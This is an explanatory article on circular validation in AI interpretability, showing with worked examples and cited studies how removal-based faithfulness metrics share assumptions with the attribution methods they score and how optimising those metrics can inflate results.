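# Circular validation of interpretability methods: when the test shares the method's assumptions

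## What makes a test of an explanation circular

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model produced a particular output, or what happens inside the model as it does so. A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. Researchers have therefore devised methods that turn the computation into something a person can understand, such as a heat map over an image, a few highlighted words in a sentence, or a diagram of the internal components behind some ability. These explanations are harder to check than to produce, because judging whether one is right requires knowing the model's actual reasons, which are what the explanation is meant to reveal.

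Researchers score explanations with substitute tests. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Validation is circular when the test rests on the same assumption as the method it scores, because the method then passes whether or not that assumption is true of the model. Independent validation uses a test that the method could fail if the method's main assumption were false. The difference matters most when a developer puts interpretability results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

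### Why people cannot be the judges

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures plausibility when the test should measure faithfulness. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give an extreme example of each property without the other. They note that a copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but implausible, whereas people would be convinced by a list of the features they already consider important, even if it had nothing to do with the model.

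An explanation can be useful and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because the better-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Lyu and colleagues report a real experiment in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender, so that a map of its attention made it look unbiased.

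Without human judgment, a test needs some other link between the explanation and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the literature got this link from three assumptions, which they list without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues offer sorting algorithms as a counterexample, since they all return the same sorted list by quite different procedures. The second is that a model gives similar outputs on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third, the linearity assumption, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Most of the tests in use rely on this third assumption, including those that delete the "important" words from a sentence and check whether the model's confidence falls.

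### The methods under test

An attribution method scores each input feature (a word, a pixel) by its importance to one output. Here *s*(*x*) is the model's score for its prediction on input *x*, such as the probability of the predicted class, and *x*ᵢ is feature *i*. Some methods also need a reference input *x*′, such as a black image, to represent "nothing there". The definitions below follow Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The last column matters for circularity.

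| Method | Score for feature *i* | What happens to absent features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | Size of the slope ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*: how fast the output moves when the feature changes slightly | The method removes nothing |
| Gradient × input | *x*ᵢ · ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ | It removes nothing, but in a linear model the score equals the effect of setting the feature to zero |
| Integrated gradients | (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) times the average of ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ along the straight line from *x*′ to *x* | All features move together toward *x*′ |
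| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *i*) | A fixed replacement value takes the feature's place |
| LIME | Coefficient of *i* in a simple linear model that imitates *s* on many randomly masked copies of *x*, with nearby copies counting for more | Random groups of features disappear |
| SHAP | Average change in *s* when *i* joins the features already present, over all orders of arrival | Reference values usually take their place |
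| RISE | Average of *s* over random masks that leave *i* visible | Random groups of features disappear |

These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "This movie is great. I love it." a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.93 if either "great" or "love" is removed, and to 0.50 if both are. Occlusion gives each word 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, which makes both look irrelevant. SHAP, with these two words as the only features, considers both orders of adding them. Adding "great" first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.93, and adding it second raises it from 0.93 to 0.95, so its average contribution is (0.43 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.225. Each word can largely substitute for the other, which the linearity assumption does not allow for.

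Slopes can also understate a feature's contribution. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with a single feature, *s*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*). At *x* = 1 the curve has flattened and the slope is only about 0.034, although the feature accounts for the whole rise of 0.993 from *x* = 0. Integrated gradients returns 0.993 because it averages the slope over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Other methods, known as mechanistic interpretability, study the model's internals. A circuit is a subset of internal components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. They usually look for circuits by ablation, which means replacing an internal signal with zero, an average, or its value on another input to see what depends on it. An interchange intervention copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes as it would under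 a proposed algorithm. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept.

### The scores that work by removal

The most common tests of attribution methods remove features and measure what happens to the output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still lists them as the usual way to assess faithfulness. Two of them come from DeYoung and colleagues. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, restate them, for a set *R* of features that an explanation singles out:

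comprehensiveness(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure drops in confidence. High comprehensiveness is good because removing the features should lower confidence, while low sufficiency is good because the features alone should nearly preserve the prediction. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that larger always means better, as Shanklin and colleagues do in their table of eight metrics, so readers have to check which convention is in use. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports similar inconsistency across the field, with one term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same one.

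The deletion and insertion curves extend the idea to a full ranking. Let *S*ₖ be the *k* features with the highest attribution scores, out of *d* in total. For *k* = 0, 1, …, *d*:

deletion curve: *s*(*x* without *S*ₖ)

insertion curve: *s*(*x* with only *S*ₖ)

A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so researchers report the area under each curve, where smaller is better for deletion and larger is better for insertion. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *S*ₖ) over *k*. Comprehensiveness is this drop at a single *k*. The removal rule is whatever replaces a feature when a test "removes" it, such as zero, blur, noise or a mask token. With the same steps and the same removal rule, AOPC equals *s*(*x*) minus the average height of the deletion curve, so AOPC and the deletion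 area rank explanations identically.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, however, can give opposite results for the same explanation. Suppose the model still gives 0.92 when only "great" remains in the film review. The explanation "great" then has a sufficiency of 0.03, close to ideal, but a comprehensiveness of 0.02, close to useless. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

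### Three ways for a test to be circular

A test is most plainly circular when its metric performs the same computation as the method. The comprehensiveness of the explanation "great" and the occlusion score of "great" were both 0.02, because both were calculated as 0.95 − 0.93. For any model, the word that occlusion ranks first must also be the one-word explanation with the highest comprehensiveness. Lyu and colleagues say that removal tests implicitly take one removal-based explanation method as the ground truth, and they call this the tests' most fundamental assumption. They cite a demonstration that AOPC reduces to leave-one-out under limits on the number of features. For some metrics, there is also a proof that no method can score better than occlusion.

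Some evaluations of integrated gradients have the same defect. They test whether the attribution scores add up to *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Each score is the average slope of *s* with respect to a feature along the line from *x*′ to *x*, multiplied by the change in that feature. By the chain rule, these scores must sum to the total change in *s*. This holds for every differentiable function, including an untrained network with random weights, so only a numerical or programming error could make integrated gradients fail the test. Sarpong and Commey write that methods that satisfy completeness "pass trivially".

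More often, the metric and the method use different computations but share an assumption about the model. Suppose an image classifier recognises a crow by its black plumage, and a researcher runs integrated gradients with an all-black reference image. Every fully black pixel gets a score of zero, because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0. The researcher then runs a deletion test that removes pixels by painting them black. This doesn't change pixels that are already black, so the plumage again appears not to matter. Both results follow from treating black as "absent", and neither shows whether the model relied on the plumage. A test that replaced pixels with grey could have exposed the mistake.

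LIME and comprehensiveness share a less obvious assumption, that a model's response to a sentence with words removed shows how it handles the intact sentence. A sentence missing half its words is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data, and Lyu and colleagues point out that the model's confidence may fall simply because the input no longer makes sense. They consider this problem worse for text than for images, because removing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical, while removing one pixel changes almost nothing.

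Similar problems arise in work on model internals. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, identify what the usual metric for each standard method leaves untested. If an interchange intervention changes the output, the effect may have run through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. If turning up a sparse autoencoder's feature changes the model's behaviour, the feature has some causal influence, but the autoencoder's dictionary may still be one of many arbitrary ways to divide the same activity into features. They summarise the problem as "validation is not identification", meaning that a measured effect does not establish that the proposed mechanism caused it.

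Lin and Liu also checked how often papers used the metric in place of the missing assumption. Eight of ten hand-picked papers did so fully or partly. In a larger set of 30, 19 did so under a strict coding rule and 26 under a lenient one. The coders of the larger set read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and their agreement was moderate at best, so the counts suggest that the practice is common but are not a reliable estimate of its frequency.

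The remaining way to make a test circular is to choose an explanation and score it on the same data. A team might build a circuit from the components whose ablation has the largest effect on a hundred prompts, and report how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the same prompts. Or it might try six attribution methods with four removal rules each and publish the best of the 24 deletion scores, whose lead over the others will be partly due to luck.

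Neuroscientists argued publicly over this error in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that studies frequently reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures. Noise should have made such high correlations very rare. If two measures have reliabilities of, say, 0.7 and 0.8, their expected correlation is at most √(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.75, even when the underlying quantities are perfectly correlated. Vul and colleagues traced the excess to selection. Many researchers had kept only the voxels whose correlation with the personality measure passed a threshold, and had then reported the correlation for those same voxels. With so many noisy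 voxels, those that pass the threshold tend to be ones whose correlations were inflated by chance.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the general problem as "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). Their simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, models a brain region with no true difference between two conditions. A significant difference appears (p < 0.01) when the same data are used to define the region and to test it, but not when independent data are used to define it. Begley's *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* reports that the group examined 134 fMRI papers from one year of five leading journals and found that 57 contained at least one case of double dipping.

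Researchers disagreed about how much damage this did. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) rejected the charge for whole-brain regressions, arguing that these find and test a region in a single valid step. The lesson still applies to interpretability, because selection on noise inflates a score regardless of how much it contributed to the problem in brain imaging.

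The standard remedy is to make selections on one half of the data and score them on the other. This works for double dipping but not for the other kinds of circularity. New photographs of crows would produce the same agreement between a black reference image and a black deletion test, and completeness holds on every input. Rubinov (2023) argues in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that researchers who reason circularly can also present existing knowledge as a new discovery when they fail to test a hypothesis against benchmark facts. He estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade.

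### How much a circular pass is worth

Passing a circular test is weak evidence that a method is faithful, though seldom worthless. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a faithful method is to pass than an unfaithful one. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a method is faithful, and a faithful method would pass the test 90% of the time. If a shared assumption lets an unfaithful method pass 80% of the time, a pass raises confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If an unfaithful method would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises confidence to about 82%. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by construction, so it passes a completeness test whether or not it is faithful, and confidence stays at 50%.

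Most real pairings fall between these cases. LIME can fail a comprehensiveness test despite the shared assumption because it drew too few masked copies, a linear model fits the network badly, or the code has a bug. A pass makes these problems less likely. It supports the claim that LIME found words whose deletion lowers the score, but adds little support for the claim that the model relied on those words in the intact sentence. A failure would be more informative than usual because the test favours LIME.

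The same test can be circular for one method and fairly independent for another. Occlusion scores features by removing them, and the comprehensiveness test also removes features. Gradient saliency removes nothing, so a good comprehensiveness score is stronger evidence for it than for occlusion. A bad score for saliency is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the saliency map or with the removal rule. Rankings that compare the two methods by removal scores are hard to trust because the test favors occlusion.

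Shanklin and colleagues in effect defend the removal scores. They argue that a reader can take a set of highlighted words to mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support it, and that different metrics test different claims. If the claim is only that deleting the words would lower the model's confidence, then comprehensiveness tests it directly, and occlusion deserves its perfect score on one-word explanations. That seems right for this limited claim. The test becomes circular when researchers go from "deleting these words lowers the score" to "these words are why the model answered as it did". Researchers take that step easily because, as Lyu and colleagues note, the field mostly defines faithfulness ad hoc, through whichever metric a paper uses. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes a similar loop in AI benchmarks, where the test gradually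 comes to define the ability it was supposed to measure.

Lyu and colleagues also hold that the more tests a method passes, the more confidence it deserves. This is sound when a method can fail one test and still pass another. But comprehensiveness, AOPC and the deletion curve all summarise the same drops in the same score. When they also share a removal rule, passing all three justifies little more confidence than passing one.

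## Every faithfulness score has an explanation that maximises it

Computing a removal score takes only the model, the input and the explanation, so anyone who can compute it can also search for the explanation that scores highest, without learning anything about the model's real reasons. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why researchers don't do this. Researchers usually design a method around some idea of importance, such as the slope of the output, and then report that it scores well on comprehensiveness. If comprehensiveness measures the quality of an explanation, they could search for the highest-scoring explanation directly. But if that explanation would be a bad one, a high score isn't good evidence for the other methods either.

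### Explanations that solve a metric

For a metric *m* and an input *x*, Zhou and Shah say that an explanation *e*\* solves *m* if *m*(*x*, *e*\*) ≥ *m*(*x*, *e*) for every explanation *e*. (They flip the sign of metrics where lower is better.) If a metric depends only on the order of the features, a solution must exist, because a sentence of *L* words has only *L*! orders and at least one of them scores highest.

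Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion, which was already in common use, maximises two faithfulness metrics. Deletion rank correlation deletes each word on its own and correlates the ranks of the resulting drops in the predicted class's probability with the ranks of the attribution scores. Occlusion uses those drops as its scores, so the metric correlates a list with itself and returns 1. The decision flip test deletes the top-ranked word and checks whether the predicted class changes. Occlusion ranks the word with the largest drop first, and deleting that word is the most likely to change the class. With two classes, deleting it is guaranteed to change the class if deleting any single word would, because the class changes once its probability falls below 0.5. With three or more classes this can fail, because deleting another word might cause a smaller drop but shift more probability to a single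 rival class.

### Three orders, three winners

Suppose a review contains the words "great", "superb" and "movie". A model scores it 0.9 if "great" or "superb" is present, plus 0.1 if "movie" is present, so the full review gets 1.0. Deleting either "great" or "superb" alone changes nothing because the other is still there, while deleting "movie" lowers the score by 0.1. Occlusion gives the three words 0, 0 and 0.1, so it ranks "movie" first. Its deletion rank correlation is 1. An explanation that ranks "great" first, "superb" second and "movie" last gets about −0.87.

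Comprehensiveness reverses the ranking. Zhou and Shah average it over every step of the deletion, from no words removed to all of them, which makes it the same as AOPC. With the order great, superb, movie, the four drops are 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.475. With movie, great, superb, they are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, which average 0.30. Sufficiency, averaged in the same way over the steps of adding words back, is best for yet another order.

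| Order, most important first | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| movie, great, superb | 0.87 (1 if "great" and "superb" tie) | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| great, superb, movie | −0.87 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| great, movie, superb | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The last order wins on sufficiency because "superb" adds nothing once "great" is back, so "movie" should come next.

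Zhou and Shah use a similar sentence to argue that the decision flip test is too restrictive when a text contains synonyms, and they see it as an advantage of comprehensiveness that it also removes several words at once. Their argument seems right here, but this is easy to see only because we know the model's rule in advance. For a real network, the table would list three winning explanations, and we would have no known rule for choosing between them.

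Another metric, infidelity, checks the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. It perturbs the input at random, adds up the scores of the changed features, and takes the squared difference between this sum and the actual change in the output. This is the error of a linear regression, and Sarpong and Commey report that the metric's inventors derived its optimum, a least-squares solution. If every combination of deletions in the film review is equally likely, the solution gives "great" and "superb" about 0.34 each and "movie" about −0.01. The sign for "movie" is wrong, since deleting it always lowers the score. A linear model can't represent "either word is enough", and least squares assigns part of the resulting error to "movie".

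### Turning an explainer into a metric

Conversely, every explanation method maximises some metric. For a method *d*, one such metric is *m*(*x*, *e*) = −‖*e* − *d*(*x*)‖, the negative distance between an explanation *e* and the one that *d* produces. Method *d* then gets the best possible score, zero, on every input. Zhou and Shah call this the duality of definition and evaluation: any idea about importance can be used to produce explanations or to grade them. By convention, researchers use gradients almost only to produce explanations, comprehensiveness and sufficiency almost only to grade them, and occlusion for both.

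Distance from LIME would be an obviously circular test of LIME, and Zhou and Shah themselves describe such a step as "seemingly unjustifiable circular logic". But a metric can have the same property without looking circular. Shanklin and colleagues studied a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the decision, as US law requires. The procedure uses a form of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among factors such as credit history, and then names the *k* largest. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a faithfulness score that looks like an ordinary removal test. It replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference applicant's values and correlates the fall in predicted risk with the share of the named factors in each group. But this score ranks all notices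 of a given length exactly as the procedure does, so no notice of the same length can score higher than the one the procedure produces.

They wanted to expose the procedure's assumptions, and they argue that a metric has to be justified by the setting, including the form of the notice, the rules on what it must disclose and the purpose of disclosure. If duality holds, some outside argument of this kind is unavoidable, since scoring best on a metric can't justify the method when the metric itself still needs justifying.

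### Searching for the best explanation

The explanation that maximises comprehensiveness or sufficiency is harder to find than occlusion. Sentences in SST, the film-review dataset that Zhou and Shah used, average 19 words, and 19 words can be ordered in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways. Zhou and Shah used beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the best partial orders at each step. This works because both metrics are sums over steps, and each step depends only on which words have come so far, so a partial order can be scored before it is complete.

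The film review shows why the search has to keep more than one candidate. If the target is comprehensiveness alone, deleting "movie" is the best first step, with a drop of 0.1 against 0 for the other words. A search that kept only that candidate would have to include "movie" in every later set of deletions. Keeping two candidates leaves "great" available at the next step, where deleting "superb" as well produces a drop of 0.9.

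Zhou and Shah kept 100 candidates and maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify these reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task). The table also includes three metrics that the search did not target.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Class flips when top word goes | Share of words deleted before a flip (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation |
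| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

The search also scored best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately. Zhou and Shah suggest that one explanation could be optimal for both, which may often be nearly true, although the three-word review is a counterexample. When it kept only one candidate, the search still scored 0.697 and was faster than LIME, taking 0.38 seconds per sentence compared with 4.75.

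In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) had already searched for high-scoring explanations on six text datasets. Their best search method beat the next-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. When every method had the same computing budget, it was also the only one that consistently beat random search, which tries random explanations and keeps the best. The methods that did not consistently beat random search included LIME and integrated gradients, which people chose partly for their scores on such metrics.

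### Is it legitimate to optimise the metric?

One objection is that the search might find explanations that score well without being faithful. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah take the objection seriously, but after several checks they conclude that optimising the score is legitimate and recommend their explainer for general use.

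Zhou and Shah first checked other metrics (see the table above). Beam search came first on one, close to the top on another, and third on deletion rank correlation, where occlusion wins by construction. Random explanations came first on a further metric, which Zhou and Shah rejected as flawed. It adds words back from least to most important and gives a high score if confidence rises throughout. But a correct ranking starts with the words that count against the prediction, so confidence should fall at first. These results make crude overfitting to one formula unlikely. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because all the metrics delete words from the same sentences and use the same model's confidence. The metric that beam search won, the share of words deleted before the prediction flips, also uses the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness.

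The search might also have exploited words that matter only in one odd, half-deleted sentence. To test this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, which should make such a score collapse. The beam search scores fell slightly faster than the others on two metrics but stayed comparable or better even with many words ranked out of order.

In the most independent check, which used known answers, beam search did about as well as existing methods and had a clear lead only when the test resembled the metric it maximises. Zhou and Shah randomised the labels of the reviews, planted words or sentences that revealed the new labels, and retrained the model so that it had to rely on the planted text. Beam search, LIME and occlusion all found single planted words perfectly. When only positive reviews received a planted sentence, beam search placed 92% of the sentence's words among the top-ranked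 ones, against 84% for LIME. When both classes received one, beam search fell to 67%, behind LIME and occlusion at 72%. Zhou and Shah explain the difference by the match between the test and the metric. If only positive reviews contain a planted sentence, deleting it produces what looks like a negative review, which is the change that comprehensiveness measures. If both classes contain one, deleting it doesn't produce an example of the other class.

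They also point out why tests with known answers differ in kind from removal scores. Accuracy also has a maximiser, the list of correct labels, but a classifier has no access to those labels during the test. A removal score has no hidden answer key, so an explainer can use everything the evaluator uses, whereas planted text provides such a key.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, ran a comparable check on chains of thought, the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. They trained three models to do better on one faithfulness metric and then measured the others. Four of their metrics corrupt the written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and measure how the answer changes. Training on one of these four improved another of the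 four in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Gains spread more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons, from a metric that erases the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights. The training changes the model as well as its explanations, so a higher score may not mean a more accurate account of the same reasoning. Still, the results suggest that improvement on one metric is a poor predictor of improvement even on similar metrics.

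Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by "demonstrable utility", a measurable benefit in some practical task such as finding a model's mistakes. Searching over the model's outputs cannot solve such a test. But an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with their misleading highlighter.

### Training on the score

Later work has followed the suggestion and trained networks to produce high-scoring explanations. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation that is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once and presents it as a theoretical ground truth. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, but none does for the three-word review, because deletion and insertion have different best orders. In practice, Guo and colleagues use the ten metrics to filter out poor explanations from existing methods, train a network on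 the rest, and compare it with those methods on the same metrics. The network had the best average rank on ten of twelve tasks and tied with occlusion on the other two. They tested it on held-out examples, which prevents selection on noise but doesn't remove the overlap between training and test metrics. The LIME and SHAP baselines were also weak, because they used only ten samples per explanation.

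Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state the condition more explicitly. They argue that if the insertion and deletion curves capture something desirable, optimising them directly is the principled approach. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank pixels using the internal representations of a frozen image classifier. Each training step draws a random number *k*, keeps the top *k* pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for its original class. The average of that probability over *k* is the area under the insertion curve.

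Møller and colleagues' main result is the insertion area minus the deletion area, averaged over four classifiers on ImageNet photographs. This score is essentially the objective Ra-NEM was trained on, computed with two of the three removal rules used in training. As they write the formula, the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, which makes it the insertion curve read backwards. Ra-NEM scored highest, at 0.494. The runner-up, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), scored 0.455 on the three classifiers where they could run it. But Ra-NEM came only fifth on one classifier, VGG16, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. They suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map without checking it against the classifier's output, so it sometimes highlights the wrong region.

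The gains on scores outside the training objective are smaller or less informative:

- Ra-NEM had to delete 17% of an image to change the prediction of ResNet50 and 21% for ConvNeXt, against 24% and 44% for RISE. This is a large gain on a score it was not trained on, but one that also removes pixels and replaces them with zeros. Møller and colleagues report it for only two classifiers, and VGG16 is not one of them.
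- Its maps changed least when the input changed slightly, with an average sensitivity of 0.152 against 0.189 for IBA. But IBA's average omits the fourth classifier, where Ra-NEM did best. On the three that they share, the figures are 0.184 and 0.189, and Ra-NEM ranked first on only two of the four. A method that drew the same map for every image would get a perfect score.
- Its maps had almost no correlation (0.051) with those for a classifier with randomised weights. That is a pass but not a lead, since RISE and integrated gradients came closer to zero. Møller and colleagues call it unsurprising, because the second network sees only the classifier's internal representations.

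Ra-NEM's clearest independent advantage is speed, since it takes about 0.004 seconds while RISE takes nearly 13. The evidence that its maps are more faithful comes almost entirely from removal scores.

### High scores through a different computation

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, also optimised the insertion curve, but they did so to find out what a very high score can hide. Their optimiser works on one image at a time. It adjusts a nested series of soft masks, which can blend each pixel with a plain background instead of only keeping or removing it, and averages the masks into a single map. These maps scored far higher on insertion than those of every existing method they tested. Zhang and McMillan then looked inside the network to see how it had reached its answer.

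They first identified the internal channels that supported the prediction on the intact photograph. To do this, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the predicted class's probability, until that probability had halved. Then they recomputed the insertion curve with those channels off. The ratio ρ is the share of the insertion score that remains. If the highlighted pixels act through the original computation, ρ should be low.

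| Method (ImageNet, VGG16 / ResNet50) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | ρ (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser without constraint | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.185 / 0.207 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| Optimiser with looser constraint | 0.566 / 0.626 | 0.081 / 0.093 | 0.42 / 0.46 |
| Optimiser with stricter constraint | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.117 / 0.121 | 0.36 / 0.42 |
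| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.563 | 0.102 / 0.139 | 0.39 / 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.431 / 0.480 | 0.103 / 0.125 | 0.36 / 0.38 |

The unconstrained maps kept about four fifths of their score when the channels behind the original prediction were switched off. In a control on VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels left every method's score nearly unchanged. Zhang and McMillan use the term "pathway rerouting" for cases where the network classifies the partial image correctly, but largely through features it did not need for the whole image.

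They also gave the optimiser an all-black image and asked for each of 999 classes in turn. It produced the requested class in 93% to 100% of trials, depending on the network. The background was a different flat colour from the black image, so a soft mask could draw a pattern by mixing the two, and the evidence for the class came from the explanation itself.

Their remedy blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. It returns ρ to the ordinary range and cuts success on black images to 0.4% or less in both versions shown in the table. It also removes most of the gain over the best existing methods, which reached 0.487 and 0.566 on insertion. The looser version keeps between a fifth and a third of that gain, and the stricter one about a tenth. Some of the lost gain may have been legitimate, since the constraint could also rule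 out good maps, but much of it probably came from rerouting.

The internal measurements also have weaknesses. Every partial image changes a network's hidden state to some degree, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that ρ has no threshold at which the change becomes a problem. On a vision transformer, a version of ρ for image patches did not separate the unconstrained optimiser (0.453) from two established methods (0.467 and 0.462), although the black-image test still separated them. One variant of their constraint had a normal ρ on VGG16 but produced the requested class from a black image 95% of the time.

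These results can be reconciled with Zhou and Shah's, because a search over 19 words can only choose which real words to delete, whereas a soft mask over tens of thousands of pixels can draw new patterns. The more freedom an optimiser has, the weaker its score is as evidence about the original computation. Ra-NEM has an intermediate amount of freedom. It ranks individual pixels, but it keeps or removes each one completely, and a single network has to serve every image. Møller and colleagues did not inspect the classifier's hidden activations, so we don't know whether their maps reroute the computation, and their main score would probably not reveal it. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on ImageNet, the unconstrained optimiser has the worst deletion area but still comes first on both networks when the deletion area is subtracted from the insertion area.

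## How the rule for removing features decides which method wins

A classifier needs a number for every pixel, so a removal test has to replace a pixel's value rather than delete it. The rule for choosing the replacement can determine which attribution method scores best, even when the model is so simple that anyone can see from its formula why it produces a given output.

### Two rules, two winners

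Suppose a model computes *f* = 3*a* + *b*, and the input is *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, so the output is 8. Gradient saliency ranks *a* first, because the slopes are 3 and 1. Gradient × input ranks *b* first, because the products are 3 and 5. A deletion test removes features in ranked order and gives the better score to the ranking that makes the output fall faster.

| Removal rule | Output if *a* goes first | Output if *b* goes first | Winner |
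| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the feature to zero | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 | Gradient × input |
| Subtract 1 from the feature | 8, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 4 | Gradient saliency |

Both methods are correct. The output responds more strongly to a small change in *a*, but *b* accounts for more of the 8. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses the same contrast to argue that researchers shouldn't rank these two methods on one removal score, because a slope isn't meant to measure a contribution.

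In a linear model, replacing *x*ᵢ with a value *r*ᵢ lowers the output by *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the feature's weight. This drop doesn't depend on which features have already been removed, so the best deletion order sorts the features by this drop. Occlusion gives each feature this same score when it uses the same replacement values, and so does integrated gradients when it uses them as its reference input. The evaluator's choice of replacement values therefore determines which deletion order wins.

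Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, call this mistake "logic trap 2". A removal score is itself an attribution method, so comparing another method with it measures how similar the two are, not how faithful either is. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) similarly argues that, for images, if a brute-force search finds the pixel order with the best removal score, that order is also a valid explanation, related to occlusion.

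### The general proof and its sign error

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, state the result for linear models as two propositions:

- If the removal rule sets features to zero, then gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the lowest possible deletion area.
- If the rule adds random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then the winners are gradient saliency (keeping the sign of each slope) and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the input.

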